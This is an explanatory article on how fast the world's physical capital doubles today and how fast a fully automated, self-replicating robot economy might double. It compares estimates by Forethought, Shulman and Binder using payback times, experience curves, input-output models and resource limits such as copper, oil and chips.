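# How fast physical capital doubles today, and how fast a self-replicating robot economy could double

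## How fast does the world's physical capital double today, and what holds it to that pace?

Physical capital is the stock of machines, vehicles, buildings, roads, power lines and other produced things that an economy uses to make more things and to house and move its people. The world's stock takes roughly 20 to 25 years to double. Several writers on advanced AI argue that it could grow far faster under full automation, meaning that machines can do every task in production, including building more machines. *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a Forethought research note by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, estimates that a self-replicating robot workforce would take about a year for each of its first doublings and days or weeks for its fastest. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) takes a different approach and also estimates a doubling time of about a year, for a whole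 automated economy using present-day American production methods.

Doubling time is ln 2 (about 0.69) divided by the continuous growth rate. Capital that grows 3% a year doubles in about 23 years, and at 5% it doubles in about 14. Doubling in one year takes a continuous rate of 69%, about 23 times the present pace of roughly 3%. These rates are net of depreciation, the share of the stock that wears out or goes out of service each year. An economy has to replace that share before the stock can grow.

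### Capital, output and robots today

Statisticians estimate the world's stock of physical capital from records of investment. They take last year's capital, subtract depreciation and add the year's new investment, which is called the perpetual inventory method. The most widely used international set of these estimates is the Penn World Table, whose current edition covers 185 countries up to 2023 (Groningen Growth and Development Centre, *Penn World Table version 11.0 is published*, 2025).

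The method needs a starting value for capital. *Capital-to-output ratios* (2011), a short technical note that uses an earlier edition of the table, follows the usual practice and sets the first year's capital at investment ÷ (g + δ), where g is the growth rate of investment and δ is the depreciation rate, set at 6% in the note. The formula assumes that when investment grows steadily, capital eventually grows at the same rate. The growth of world investment therefore gives a rough estimate of the growth of world capital. According to IndexMundi's *World*, a reprint of World Bank data, world investment rose from $15.7 trillion in 2007 to $22.5 trillion in 2019 after inflation, or 3.0% a year. At that rate, capital would double in 23 years. Investment had grown faster in the years just before that period, so capital was probably growing a little faster than 3%.

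Physical capital can also be measured by mass instead of price. In *Global human-made mass exceeds all living biomass*, Elhacham, Ben-Uri and colleagues (2020) estimated that the solid objects people have made and still use weighed about 1,100 billion tonnes in 2020, up from about 35 billion in 1900. They found that this mass had doubled roughly every 20 years over the past century, with growth peaking at over 5% a year just after the Second World War. Their figure for recent additions, 30 billion tonnes a year, is a little under 3% of the stock, which implies a doubling time nearer 25 years.

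*Global socioeconomic material stocks rise 23-fold over the 20th century* (Krausmann, Wiedenhofer and colleagues, 2017) reports that material stocks grew by an average of about 2.9% a year from 1900 to 2010, doubling every 24 years. This adds little independent confirmation, since Elhacham and colleagues took their series from later work by the same group. The agreement between tonnes and investment data is stronger evidence because the two measures have different weaknesses. Mass is mostly concrete and gravel, and a tonne of road bed counts as much as a tonne of chip-making equipment, while investment data depend on how well statisticians have removed inflation.

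World output grows about as fast as capital, around 3% a year after inflation. Economists have long observed that the two grow together, and they count this among the Kaldor facts, named after Nicholas Kaldor. In the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*, Shulman, an independent researcher, says global output doubles in "a couple of decades". Some sources instead give 15 years for the world economy, which would require growth of 4.6% a year, faster than real output has grown in recent decades. Real growth of 3% plus 1.6 points of inflation equals 4.6%, so the 15-year figure fits the economy's size in current dollars much better than the quantity of goods it produces.

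The number of industrial robots grows faster than capital as a whole. According to Forethought's note, the number of robots in the world most recently doubled in six years. The International Federation of Robotics (IFR), the industry's trade association, counted 2.7 million robots at work in factories in 2019 (*Record 2.7 Million Robots Work In Factories Around The Globe*, 2020) and 5 million in 2025 (*Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*). The 2025 count was more than twice the number seven years earlier. At the average growth rate between 2019 and 2025, the stock doubles in just under seven years. Growth has also slowed, from 12% in 2019 to 9% in 2025, and at the 2025 rate the stock doubles in eight years.

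Depreciation already slows the growth of the robot stock. Factories installed more than 600,000 robots in 2025, but the stock grew by only about 400,000, so on these rounded figures nearly a third of the new robots replaced old ones going out of service. People still do much of the work of making robots, so this growth is not self-replication. Robots can grow at 10% a year because they are a small enough part of industry to draw steel, electronics and engineers from the rest of the economy. The capital stock as a whole can't grow this way, because it has no larger economy to draw on.

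### The growth equation

What sets the pace of the whole stock is a matter of bookkeeping:

growth of capital = (share of output invested × output ÷ capital) − depreciation

Suppose, using round illustrative values, the world invests 26% of its output, its capital is worth 3.5 years of output, and 4.5% of the capital wears out each year. New investment then equals 0.26 ÷ 3.5, or 7.4% of the capital stock each year. Subtracting the 4.5% that wears out leaves growth of 2.9% a year and a doubling time of about 24 years.

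The result is sensitive to its inputs. With the 6% depreciation rate from *Capital-to-output ratios* and everything else unchanged, growth falls to 1.4% a year and the doubling time rises to almost 50 years. The equation is therefore a poor way to measure the pace, and the direct evidence above is better, but the equation is useful for showing where output goes. In the original example, nearly 16% of output replaces worn-out capital, about 10% adds to the stock, and people and governments consume the other 74%. Binder describes the same pattern, with consumption taking about four-fifths of output and most of the rest replacing old capital.

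It seems capital could grow much faster if the world invested more of its output. If the world invested everything it produced, and each unit of capital kept yielding as much output as before, annual investment would equal 1 ÷ 3.5, or 28.6%, of the capital stock. After depreciation, capital would grow by 24% a year and double in roughly three years. Investing half of output would give growth of about 10% a year and a doubling in seven years.

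### Labour as the limiting input

An economy cannot invest all its output, because people have to eat. Even if it could, it would not keep up 24% growth for long, because the second condition, constant output per unit of capital, would no longer hold. Machines need people to run, feed, mend and supervise them, and doubling the number of machines does not double the number of people.

Economists commonly describe this with a production function in which output is proportional to capital to the power of one third times labour to the power of two thirds. The exponents correspond to the shares of income that go to owners of capital and to workers. With labour and technology fixed, doubling capital raises output by only 26%, since 2^(1/3) = 1.26. If each machine needed its own operator, doubling the machines would add no output because the second set would stand idle. The formula gives a larger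 gain because it allows some substitution of capital for labour, as when firms give each worker better tools.

Even this milder version is enough to stop growth. The table shows an economy that starts from the example's values and invests all its output while its workforce and technology stay fixed.

| Capital (today = 1) | Output (today = 1) | Output per unit of capital, per year | Growth of capital, per year |
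|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.286 | 24% |
| 2 | 1.26 | 0.180 | 13.5% |
| 4 | 1.59 | 0.113 | 6.8% |
| 8 | 2.00 | 0.071 | 2.6% |
| 16 | 2.52 | 0.045 | 0% |

After three doublings, a society that consumes nothing adds to its capital more slowly than the world does now. After four, replacing what wears out takes the economy's entire output. Any actual society would stop long before that, since each additional machine earns its owner less than the one before. The modest share of output that goes into new capital today is therefore partly due to scarce labour. As Binder puts it, more factories would be of no use because there would be no workers to staff them. Over decades, the capital stock can grow only about as fast as the workforce and its productivity combined.

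China in the 1950s shows how fast a government can build up capital when it has many workers and few machines. In *Capital Stock at Constant National Prices for China*, a Penn World Table series on FRED, the data service of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, the stock rises from $398 billion in 1952 to $819 billion in 1960, doubling in just under eight years. It grew by 16% in 1959, in the middle of the Great Leap Forward, Mao Zedong's forced industrialisation drive, which pulled labour off the farms and ended in famine. Even with an enormous rural population to draw on, growth from 1952 to 1960 averaged 9% a year.

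Full automation would change one term in the equation. If machines could do all the work, factories could produce labour, so doubling the capital stock could include doubling the workforce. Output per unit of capital would no longer fall as the stock grew, and the 24% in the first row of the table would hold in every row for as long as raw materials, land and energy kept up. Capital could then compound at a constant high rate, which is impossible with a fixed workforce. Owners would also have a reason to reinvest much more than a quarter of output, because they would not need to find staff for each extra factory. The equation does not predict how much owners and governments would actually reinvest.

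Shulman uses evidence from human populations to argue that output would double if machines and workers doubled together. When a country's population doubles and its capital has had time to adjust, output generally doubles or more, and Japan became rich with a large, dense population and few natural resources per person. Computers have had no comparable effect, although the amount of calculation they perform has grown by a factor of billions. Shulman estimates that each doubling of computing power has brought the computer industry only about a fifth of a doubling in revenue. The reason, Shulman argues, is that computers could do only a small portion of the economy's tasks, so a shortage of everything else limited the value of more computing. This explains why faster chips have not yet sped up the growth of capital. It also means that faster growth depends heavily on automation being full,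 because tasks that still need people would continue to act as the fixed input.

The three-year figure is not a forecast for an automated economy. Its 3.5 years' worth of capital includes houses, offices and roads that contribute little to making new machines, and an industrial base devoted to its own expansion could do without most of them. Automated factories could also run through the night. But the robots and computers that took over from human workers would be additional capital to build and replace. The estimates of about one year come from looking at factories, robots and supply chains directly.

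### Physical quantity and GDP

Today, the number of machines and gross domestic product (GDP, the market value of everything an economy produces in a year) grow at similar enough rates that the difference rarely matters. If machines built machines, their number would grow faster than GDP, because the goods that multiplied fastest would also fall in price fastest.

Suppose an economy produces 100 machines and 100 haircuts a year, each priced at one dollar. Automation then doubles yearly machine production four times, to 1,600, while the number of haircuts stays the same. The price of a machine falls to a sixteenth of a dollar. People still spend 200 dollars in total, so output in current dollars has not grown. At the old prices, output has risen 8.5-fold, from 200 to 1,700 dollars. At the new prices, it has risen only 1.9-fold, because each machine now counts for a sixteenth as much as a haircut.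 Statistical agencies often take the geometric mean of the two, which here gives a fourfold rise in real GDP, even though machine production has risen 16-fold.

Money values can also overstate the growth of physical capital. Brassac, Dietrich and colleagues (2025) report in *Global Wealth Accumulation and Ownership Patterns, 1800-2025* that the world's wealth rose from 390% of a year's net output in 1980 to more than 625% in 2025. Part of that increase came from rising asset prices. When land or shares double in price, their owners are richer, but there are no more machines than before.

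Binder therefore forecasts physical output and does not convert it into GDP, arguing that automation would upend the prices any conversion relies on. In Binder's view, military power and material abundance depend on how much gets built, not on what it costs. But adding cranes to kilowatt-hours also requires a set of weights, and prices are the usual ones. In the special case where an economy expands in fixed proportions, cranes, electricity, robots and everything else double in the same time, so the economy's doubling time does not depend on the weights.

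## How soon could robots and factories pay for copies of themselves?

An asset's payback time is the time it takes to produce output worth its own cost. A robot that costs $50,000 and does $200,000 worth of work a year has a payback time of three months. If production were fully automated and owners reinvested everything, payback time would largely determine the growth rate.

The doubling time is shorter than the payback time if each new robot starts work as soon as it exists. Suppose payback takes a year. In the first month, the robots produce a twelfth of their own value in new robots, which add to production from the second month, and growth compounds. The continuous growth rate is 1 ÷ payback time, so the doubling time is 0.69 × payback time, or just over eight months in this case.

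In practice, robots wear out and take time to build. If a tenth of them wore out each year, the doubling time would rise by about a month, but delays matter more. *The AI industrial explosion part 3* (Binder, 2026) gives a simple formula for their effect: g = r × e^(−gT), where g is the growth rate, r is 1 ÷ payback time, and T is the delay between producing the value and having the new machine at work. With a one-year payback and a six-month delay, doubling takes almost exactly a year. With a five-month payback, the same delay raises the doubling time from three and a half months to six and a half. Shulman and Forethought both treat payback time as a rough doubling time, which is fair for paybacks of about a year but too optimistic for much shorter ones.

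### Shulman's route from human hands to robots

Shulman set out the argument in a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)*. It starts when AI is plentiful and can match the best human experts at cognitive work. Robots are still scarce, so physical labour limits production more than cognitive labour does. At first, people would do the physical work while an AI watched through a phone on a headset and told them what to do. Shulman argues that even factory workers spend much of their time looking and deciding, and that many other people work in offices, so a rich country could expand its manual labour about tenfold.

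The next step is to convert car factories to making robots. The car industry is far larger than the robot industry, with output of over 60 million cars a year and revenue of more than $2 trillion. Shulman estimates that the mass of machinery in those cars would make a billion human-sized robots a year, which allows 90 kilograms per robot if a car weighs 1.5 tonnes. But the revenue wouldn't pay for that many robots at present prices. It comes to $2,000 per robot, and at Shulman's own price of $50,000 it would pay for only 40 million. To make a billion a year, robots would have to become about as cheap per kilogram as cars. Shulman imagines the industry then growing tenfold, to 10 billion robots a year, after which human muscle would add little to production.

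Shulman then asks how quickly the new machines would pay for themselves. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he compares an AI chip that costs about $30,000 with a professional who earns $100 an hour. If the chip can do the same work, it pays for itself in 300 hours, or less than two weeks of running around the clock. Robots would take longer. A human factory worker can earn $50,000 a year, and a robot that worked around the clock as well as the best workers might do work worth a few hundred thousand dollars a year. If so, a $50,000 robot would pay for itself in a few months.

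This calculation leaves out most of the cost of the factory, as Shulman told Patel. A manufacturer normally recovers that cost over about ten years, so the price of each robot includes only a small part of it. An economy that doubles in one year has to build a second factory within that year, which raises the factory cost per robot about tenfold. Shulman expects cheaper production to make up for this, since mass production, better designs and the end of wage costs could together cut costs by a factor of ten or more. He concludes that the robot industry could double in months.

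The tenfold saving is a judgement with no detailed calculation behind it. Without it, the worst case is that the whole price of a robot is factory cost and nothing gets cheaper. If the stock doubles in D years, the cost then rises by a factor of 10 ÷ D. If we treat payback time as doubling time, D equals the simple payback in years × 10 ÷ D, so D² = 10 × the simple payback. For a $50,000 robot that does $300,000 worth of work a year, the simple payback is two months and D is about 1.3 years. Shulman's savings would shorten the doubling time from a little over a year to several months. The assumption that one robot can do $300,000 worth of work a year matters at least as much.

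### Forethought's stages and estimates

Davidson and Hadshar's note for Forethought divides a similar sequence into three stages. In the first, AI directs human labour, which they estimate could raise physical output about tenfold. They multiply a doubling of workers' productivity, a tripling of organisations' productivity and a doubling of the number of manual workers, then round down from 12. This assumes that machinery keeps pace with labour. If the amount of machinery stayed the same and output rose with labour to the power of two thirds, the two doublings would raise output 2.5-fold instead of fourfold, and the total would be about 7.5-fold.

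Fully autonomous robot factories come next, and they make self-replication possible. The last stage is nanotechnology, in which very small machines build larger structures. In the Forethought podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill call this atomically precise manufacturing and discuss the case for weekly doublings.

Forethought estimates the initial doubling time of autonomous factories in two ways. One compares the value of factories' output with the value of their physical capital. American manufacturers added $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 using $5.4 trillion of physical capital, so they would need about two years to produce as much value as their capital is worth. Labour makes up roughly half the cost of producing capital goods, and robots would cost money too, but Davidson and Hadshar expect running factories day and night to more than compensate.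 They also estimate that AI management could shorten the doubling time by a factor of two to four, to a year or less.

The other method starts from a single humanoid robot. A manual worker in the United States earns about $40,000 a year. The robot works three times as many hours and, with AI directing it, is twice as productive, so its work is worth $240,000 a year. At a cost of $100,000, it pays for itself in five months. Like Shulman, Davidson and Hadshar lengthen this estimate because a growing robot population would need new factories. They add that factories now take one or two years to build, and that building them in weeks would be very expensive, if possible at all. These corrections raise the estimate to between one and two years. If human cognitive labour accounts for half the cost of a robot, cheap AI would halve the robot's cost and bring the doubling time back to about a year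 or less.

The agreement between the methods is only weak confirmation, because each gives one year only after Davidson and Hadshar cut a longer estimate by half or more to allow for cheap AI labour. The factory method also leaves out the capital in the mines, power stations and railways that supply manufacturers, and these industries tend to need more capital per dollar of output than manufacturers do.

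Forethought's note contains some slips. Its summary table inverts both formulas, giving value added ÷ capital and wage ÷ robot cost, although the calculations use them correctly. The table also gives the manufacturing figures in billions instead of trillions. More importantly, the main text puts the initial doubling time "on the order of a year", while the appendix ends with "a few years". The summary accompanying another copy of the note gives "about once per year". One year is the better reading, because the appendix's calculations point to a year or less and the factors listed just before its last line favour a shorter time. For example, people would help make the first robots, and existing factories could switch to producing them.

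### Robot prices in 2026

Humanoid robots now sell for much less than the $100,000 in Forethought's calculation. China Daily's *Humanoid robots enter mass market* (2026) reports that the average price of a humanoid from Unitree, a Chinese manufacturer, fell from 593,000 yuan (about $87,000) in 2023 to 167,000 yuan (about $25,000) in the first three quarters of 2025. Unitree's average production cost fell much less, from 73,200 yuan to 62,200 yuan (about $9,200), so most of the price cut came from a smaller margin. Self-replication depends more on the resources that go into a robot than on the price its maker charges.

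Prices vary widely with size and ability. Unitree's cheapest model, the R1, starts at 26,900 yuan ($4,000) according to China Daily and 29,900 yuan ($4,400) according to Xinhua's *Unitree makes humanoid robots more affordable* (2026). The full-size H2, which is 1.8 metres tall and weighs 70 kilograms, lists at $29,900 (*Media Monitor* (2026)). The table repeats Forethought's calculation for several larger or costlier machines, assuming each does $240,000 of work a year. The last column uses the worst case above, in which the whole price is factory cost.

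| Robot | Price | Simple payback | Worst-case doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought's assumption | $100,000 | 5 months | 24 months |
| Leju Kuavo, 2025 average | $45,000 | 10 weeks | 17 months |
| Unitree H2, list price | $29,900 | 6–7 weeks | 13 months |
| Unitree average, first three quarters of 2025 | $25,000 | 5 weeks | 12 months |
| Astribot T1, starting price | $13,300 | 3 weeks | 9 months |

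Cutting the price by three quarters only halves the worst-case doubling time, because faster doubling requires more factory building per robot. The larger problem is that none of these robots can yet do the work of six people. The H2 runs for about three hours on a charge. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *What is a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes most humanoids as research and showpiece machines or early factory and warehouse workers. If an H2 replaced just one ordinary worker, its simple payback would be nine months and its worst-case doubling time would be almost three years.

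Low prices also depend on industries that already exist. A consultant told China Daily that electric-vehicle suppliers can provide more than half of a humanoid's core components, including motors and gear reducers, without large new factories. This supports Shulman's idea of converting the car industry. It also makes current prices a poor guide to what robots would cost in an economy where every supplier has to double its capacity too.

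Production of humanoid robots is still tiny. Unitree shipped just over 5,500 in 2025, according to Xinhua's *Unitree IPO draws spotlight to China's fast-growing humanoid robot sector* (2026). A research firm cited by Modern Robotics & A.I. estimates that all makers together shipped 16,500 in the third quarter of 2026, or 66,000 a year at that pace. A billion a year would be about 15,000 times as many.

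### Experience and faster doublings

If technology didn't change, the doubling time would stay the same until resources ran short. Forethought expects it to fall because manufacturers usually find cheaper ways to make a product as they make more of it. The relationship between cost and cumulative production is called an experience curve. If robots and everything needed to make them cost half as much, the same output can pay for twice as many, and the growth rate doubles.

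Past rates of improvement vary widely. In the figures Forethought collects, production had to double one to ten times to halve costs in chemicals, and one to two and a half times in hardware. The economy as a whole needed about three doublings, and computer chips needed only a fifth of a doubling. Davidson and Hadshar treat chips as an outlier and expect the robot stock to double one to five times for each doubling of its growth rate.

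The next table shows what this range would mean if the first doubling took a year and the stock then doubled nine more times, growing about a thousandfold.

| Doublings of the stock for each doubling of its growth rate | Length of the tenth doubling | Time for all ten |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 hours | 2.0 years |
| 3 | 6–7 weeks | 4.4 years |
| 5 | 3–4 months | 5.8 years |
| No improvement | 1 year | 10 years |

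Forethought extends the projection to about 10^14 humanoids, a billion times as many as people have made so far. 5% of the sunlight reaching Earth could power that many if each used 100 watts, as human bodies do. Growth on that scale would cut the doubling time to a few days in the slowest case, a few hours in the middle case, and less than one second in the fastest. The last figure is a clear sign that the method no longer works so far beyond the data.

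The billionfold figure is also misleading for slower cases, because it reflects how few humanoids exist. Power stations, mines and factories have been in mass production for much longer and have far less room to grow before reaching the same limit. Shulman told 80,000 Hours that world energy use is around 10^13 watts, and the limit, 5% of sunlight, is 10^16 watts, so energy supply could grow only about a thousandfold. With that much growth, the same rule cuts a one-year doubling time to about five weeks in the middle case and three months in the slowest. Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge that capital with a less favourable experience curve could slow the growth of the rest.

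### Organisms as evidence

Shulman and Forethought also point to living things as proof that physical systems can copy themselves in much less than a year. Shulman told 80,000 Hours that cyanobacteria, microbes that live on sunlight, can double in as little as 12 hours, and duckweed, a small floating plant, in a couple of days. Fruit flies, which have muscles, sense organs and small brains, can multiply a hundredfold within weeks. Forethought adds rats as a more cautious comparison, because fruit flies are weak and have limited abilities. A rat population can double in about six weeks in good conditions.

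Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Shulman for 80,000 Hours, objected that larger and more complex organisms reproduce more slowly. He guessed that mouse populations double in a couple of months, and put human population growth in very good conditions at about 4% a year, a doubling time of about 17 years. An economy that makes computer chips and many other complicated goods might therefore take years to double.

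Shulman agreed that the trend is real but attributed much of it to two causes that need not apply to machines, the search for food and the time needed to learn. Wild animals spend much of their energy finding food, whereas farmers can give chickens as much as they can eat, and modern breeds in six weeks grow far larger than a wild adult. Each human brain needs years of training, while developers can train an AI once and copy it to every new computer.

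The point about learning is the stronger reply because it removes much of human childhood from the comparison. The chicken example is a less convincing model of an industry because the farm does not produce its own feed, whereas a self-replicating industrial base would have to supply its own energy and materials.

Smaller machines may also copy themselves faster. An engineer commenting on *The AI industrial explosion part 3* estimated that a machine shop with human staff could copy itself in about a year, and that running it day and night, using shorter-lived equipment and making everything a fifth of the size would cut this to about five weeks. The engineer reasoned that most industrial processes speed up in proportion as they get smaller, but listed ovens and electric motors among the exceptions.

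Organisms turn sunlight and common materials into new bodies and brains within days or weeks, so the laws of physics allow growth that fast, but this doesn't show that engineers can make steel, chips and machine tools at that speed. Cells assemble themselves from nutrients close at hand, while an industry has to mine, refine and transport its materials. Shulman told Patel that even cyanobacteria are hard to grow on a large scale, because growers have to maintain ideal conditions and then separate the product from the water. Nobody can copy a trained AI into a brain as they would into a chip, because a brain's connections grow partly at random. Forethought uses biological doubling times of days or weeks as an upper bound on the speed of robot growth, but evolution did not select organisms for building an industrial economy, so engineered machines might eventually copy themselves faster than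 animals do, or might never come close to that speed.

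## How fast could a whole automated economy grow once its supply chains are counted?

A robot factory cannot keep doubling unless its suppliers double too. Its robots contain steel, steel mills need machines, and making those machines takes more steel. If mills and mines double only every three years, a factory whose robots pay for themselves in three months will soon run short of metal. Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026) therefore calculates how fast all the industries in the supply chain could grow together.

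### Steel and machines

A simple example is an economy that makes two products, steel and machines, and has no human workers. Each machine contains 10 tonnes of steel. A machine in a steel mill makes 20 tonnes of steel a year, and a machine in a workshop makes two new machines a year. A tenth of all machines wear out each year.

A workshop machine takes six months to build a new machine, and a mill machine takes another six months to make the steel for it, so each new machine requires a year of one machine's work. With 100 machines, growth is fastest when 50 are in mills and 50 in workshops. The mills then make 1,000 tonnes of steel a year, exactly enough for the workshops to build 100 new machines. Subtracting the ten that wear out leaves a growth rate of 90% a year and a doubling time of about nine months. Ignoring the steel would give a doubling time of just over four months.

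Any other division makes the economy grow more slowly. With 80 machines in mills and 20 in workshops, the workshops can make only 40 machines a year, three quarters of the mills' capacity stands idle, and the economy grows 30% a year. If every new machine went to a workshop, the economy would reach the best mix in about eight months and then grow 90% a year.

The mathematician John von Neumann showed how to find the fastest steady growth rate for any number of industries. Let x be the list of their outputs. If people consume nothing, output has three uses:

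x = Ax + Dx + gBx

Matrix A gives the materials and services each industry uses up per unit of output, D gives the replacements for worn-out capital, and B gives the capital each industry needs. All industries grow at the same rate, g. The matrix (I − A − D)⁻¹B, where I is the identity matrix, adds up everything the supply chain must produce to expand each industry by one unit. Its largest eigenvalue is in effect the time the whole economy takes to reproduce its own capital, and the matching eigenvector is the best mix of industries. The von Neumann growth rate, g, is 1 divided by that eigenvalue. In the example, the eigenvalue is 1.11 years and the growth rate is 0.9 a year.

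### The calculation for the United States

Binder fills these matrices with American data for 2017. The government's input-output table, a record of what each industry buys from every other, covers 398 industries in enough detail for the calculation. Other accounts show industries' stocks of equipment and structures and how fast these wear out. Binder also adds the roads, water systems and public power networks that industry relies on, which raises total capital from $27 trillion to $34 trillion. The capital data cover only about 70 broader groups, so Binder assigns each detailed industry its group's average.

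If labour were free and plants ran the same hours as today, the economy could grow by 0.61 a year and double in 1.1 years. This is much faster than the 24% a year the growth equation gave for an economy that reinvests everything, partly because the fastest-growing mix of output leaves out houses and most consumer services. In this mix, machinery rises from 1.1% of output to 17%, and construction from under 5% to almost 20%.

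Labour would not be free, because robots and computers would have to replace it. Binder assumes that a $30,000 robot body does the work of four full-time employees who each cost $70,000 a year. Replacing any worker also takes computing power. A server with eight AI chips costs $425,000, including its share of the data centre, and provides enough to replace about 130 people. Robots and computing then become two extra industries in the table, each of which needs its own factories, materials and electricity.

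The next table adds assumptions one at a time. "Emergency" means that plants run around the clock with normal stops for maintenance, as in wartime. In the 168-hour case, they never stop. Binder expects an automated economy to fall between the two.

| Assumptions, each added to those above | Emergency: growth per year | Doubling time | 168 hours a week: growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
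| Free labour | 0.85 | 10 months | 1.38 | 6 months |
| Robots and computing cost money | 0.79 | 11 months | 1.26 | 7 months |
| Mining and energy need more capital | 0.70 | 12 months | 1.20 | 7 months |
| Buildings and equipment take time to finish | 0.59 | 14 months | 0.95 | 9 months |
| People consume part of output | 0.32 | 2.2 years | 0.57 | 1.2 years |

At Binder's central prices, the cost of replacing workers has little effect on growth. Binder writes in the AI Frontiers article that even a tenfold increase would not affect growth significantly, but *The AI Industrial Explosion* reports a larger effect. With robots and computing ten times as expensive, growth in the emergency case falls from 0.79 to 0.46 a year, and the doubling time rises from 11 to 18 months. Computing could cost even more than that, because plausible estimates of how much is needed to match a human brain span four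 orders of magnitude.

Binder also assumes that machines wear out at the same rate however many hours they run. If wear rose in proportion to output, growth would be 2.5 percentage points lower in the emergency case and about 9 points lower in the 168-hour case.

The results for other rich countries are similar. Using coarser OECD tables with 45 industries, and assuming free labour and present operating hours, Binder finds an average growth rate of 0.54 a year across 16 countries, or a doubling time of 1.3 years. Doubling times range from one year in France to 1.8 years in Germany. Binder leaves out Ireland and the United Kingdom because their data are distorted, and could not find reliable figures for China. The result is therefore unlikely to depend on some peculiarity of American industry, but the comparison cannot test the method, because Binder uses the same one for every country.

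Wassily Leontief, who invented input-output analysis, used it in 1945 to project American steel needs for 1950 to within a couple of percentage points, according to Binder. But that forecast was for an economy of familiar size and structure, whereas an automated economy would expand its machinery industry many times over. The calculation assumes that each additional factory would need the same inputs as the average factory does now.

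Assuming fixed technology can make the estimate too low or too high. The estimate leaves out better designs, savings from larger-scale production and the chance to rebuild processes that now suit human workers. It also assumes that robots and AI can already do all the work, and it adjusts only roughly for scarcer materials.

### Consumption and reinvestment

The input-output tables show how fast an economy could grow, but they cannot show how much of its output people would choose to reinvest. For the last row of the table, Binder uses a standard economic formula, named after Frank Ramsey:

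growth = (maximum growth − discount rate) ÷ η

The discount rate measures how much less people value consumption a year from now, and η measures how strongly they prefer to spread consumption evenly over time. The row corresponds to a discount rate of 10% and an η of 1.5. At those values, people in the emergency case consume a little under half of the output left after replacing worn-out capital. A simpler calculation by Binder gives a doubling time of 20 months if owners reinvest half of output, and consumption would double at the same rate.

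Binder argues that competition would push reinvestment higher. Suppose two countries start at the same size and could each grow at 0.8 a year. If one reinvests everything and the other half, the first will be more than twice the size of the second after two years. A reader commenting on *The AI Industrial Explosion* doubted that people would want so much output, and asked who would buy a car every other day. Others replied that factories can expand without consumer demand if their owners want weapons or vast construction projects.

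Saving matters in more conventional models too. In work by the economist Jesús Fernández-Villaverde, annual growth is 11.7% or 2.2% depending on how saving responds to automation (EconoTimes, *Economist's Automation Model Puts Annual Growth at 11.7% or 2.2%*, 2026). Grilo (2026), in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, comments that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but provide very little evidence about how likely it is. Uncertainty over saving is one good reason to accept that distinction between possibility and likelihood.

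### Construction time, ore and oil

A half-built factory produces nothing, and the faster the economy grows, the more output it loses by waiting. Tesla finished its Shanghai plant in 168 days, far less than the usual one to two years. Materials sit idle for about half the building time on average, because builders install some of them near the end. The table assumes average waits of six months for structures and one month for equipment, so it already allows for year-long construction. If the average wait for structures were two years, growth would fall from 0.79 to 0.49 a year before any other adjustment, and doubling would take 1.4 years. Slow construction could therefore add months to the doubling time, but it would still be far shorter than today's two decades.

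Faster growth would also force miners into poorer deposits. If ore contains half as much metal, they must process twice as much rock per tonne of metal, and Binder assumes that the capital needed rises roughly in proportion. Among the bulk metals, the problem is most pressing for copper, whose average ore contained about 2% metal in 1900 and contains about 0.5% now. Binder estimates that doubling the world's capital would push miners to ore with 0.37% copper and raise the capital needed per tonne of copper by 40%. Mining is such a small part of the economy that even a tenfold increase in the capital needed per tonne of copper, nickel, lead and zinc would reduce growth only from 0.79 to 0.77 a year.

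That test accounts for rising costs but not for running out of a material such as copper. People have mined about 800 million tonnes of copper, most of it still in use. Increasing the stock tenfold would take about 7 billion tonnes more, but estimates of all remaining deposits, including undiscovered ones, come to 5–6 billion. An economy that doubled every year would be ten times as large in just over three years, and it would have to replace much of its copper with aluminium, which is abundant and already carries most overhead power. For the same current, aluminium cables are thicker than copper ones but weigh about half as much.

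Oil would run short sooner. Binder estimates that building the capital now in use took about 500 billion barrels and that 1,500 billion remain, enough to build roughly three more copies of it if nothing else used oil. Natural gas could support an economy about eight times today's size, and coal a much larger one, but burning that much coal would be catastrophic for the climate. When a reader pointed out that manufacturers can already turn coal and gas into oil, Binder agreed that substitutes exist and said the oil limit applies to present methods.

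Electrification would avoid the fuel shortage but slow growth. At projected 2030 costs, the emergency rate of 0.79 a year falls to 0.50 with nuclear power alone, and to 0.45 with only solar panels and four hours of battery storage. The reader who mentioned making oil from coal and gas also objected that four hours of storage is far too little for a reliable solar supply, and Binder agreed.

The table above does not include the full effect of this change. Its adjustment for mining and energy doubles the capital needed in mining, which lowers growth only to 0.70. Applying the delay formula from the payback calculations to 0.45, with the same building delays, gives about 0.40 a year, or a doubling time of 1.7 years. If people also consumed part of output under the table's assumptions, doubling would take about three and a half years. The AI Frontiers article likewise puts the doubling time of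 an electrified economy closer to two years than one. For an economy that gives up fossil fuels without improving its technology, two years is a better estimate than the headline figure.

### The dispute over chips

One commenter on *The AI Industrial Explosion* argued that advanced chips, rather than metals or energy, might be the main bottleneck. Every automated worker needs computing power, and chip-making is very complex and its equipment takes a long time to obtain. The commenter still expected a fairly fast industrial explosion, but thought that doubling chip production every year with current technology could be difficult.

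Binder, writing as djbinder, replied that chips are only a small part of the capital an automated economy needs, even at pessimistic prices, and that a larger chip industry could compensate for long lead times. Binder acknowledged not having studied the question in detail, and said the tables could hide a chip bottleneck inside a larger industry. The commenter answered that everything depends on whether extra spending can speed up such a complicated industry, and that chips might become the limit after several doublings even if they were not at first.

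Chips could limit growth despite their small share of total cost, because even a cheap part can stop production if nobody can make more of it. An input-output model leaves out this limit by assuming that more capital always brings more output. Binder later gave each industry its own building and production delays, including long ones for chip plants, and the overall growth rate hardly changed. This answers the point about lead times better than the point about specialised equipment. Another reply in the discussion distinguished the most advanced chips, whose lithography machines may be hard to make in larger numbers, from older types, whose production manufacturers could expand much more easily. Older chips use more electricity and materials for the same computing, but the tenfold-cost case suggests that an economy could still double in about a year and a half despite a substantial penalty,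 before mining costs and delays.

### The first doubling from today's economy

The growth rates above apply once an economy has the best mix of industries. Today's economy is more like the example with too many steel mills and too few workshops. It has plenty of houses, shops and offices but few machine-tool factories, so it would need time to build up the industries that make production equipment before it could grow at those rates.

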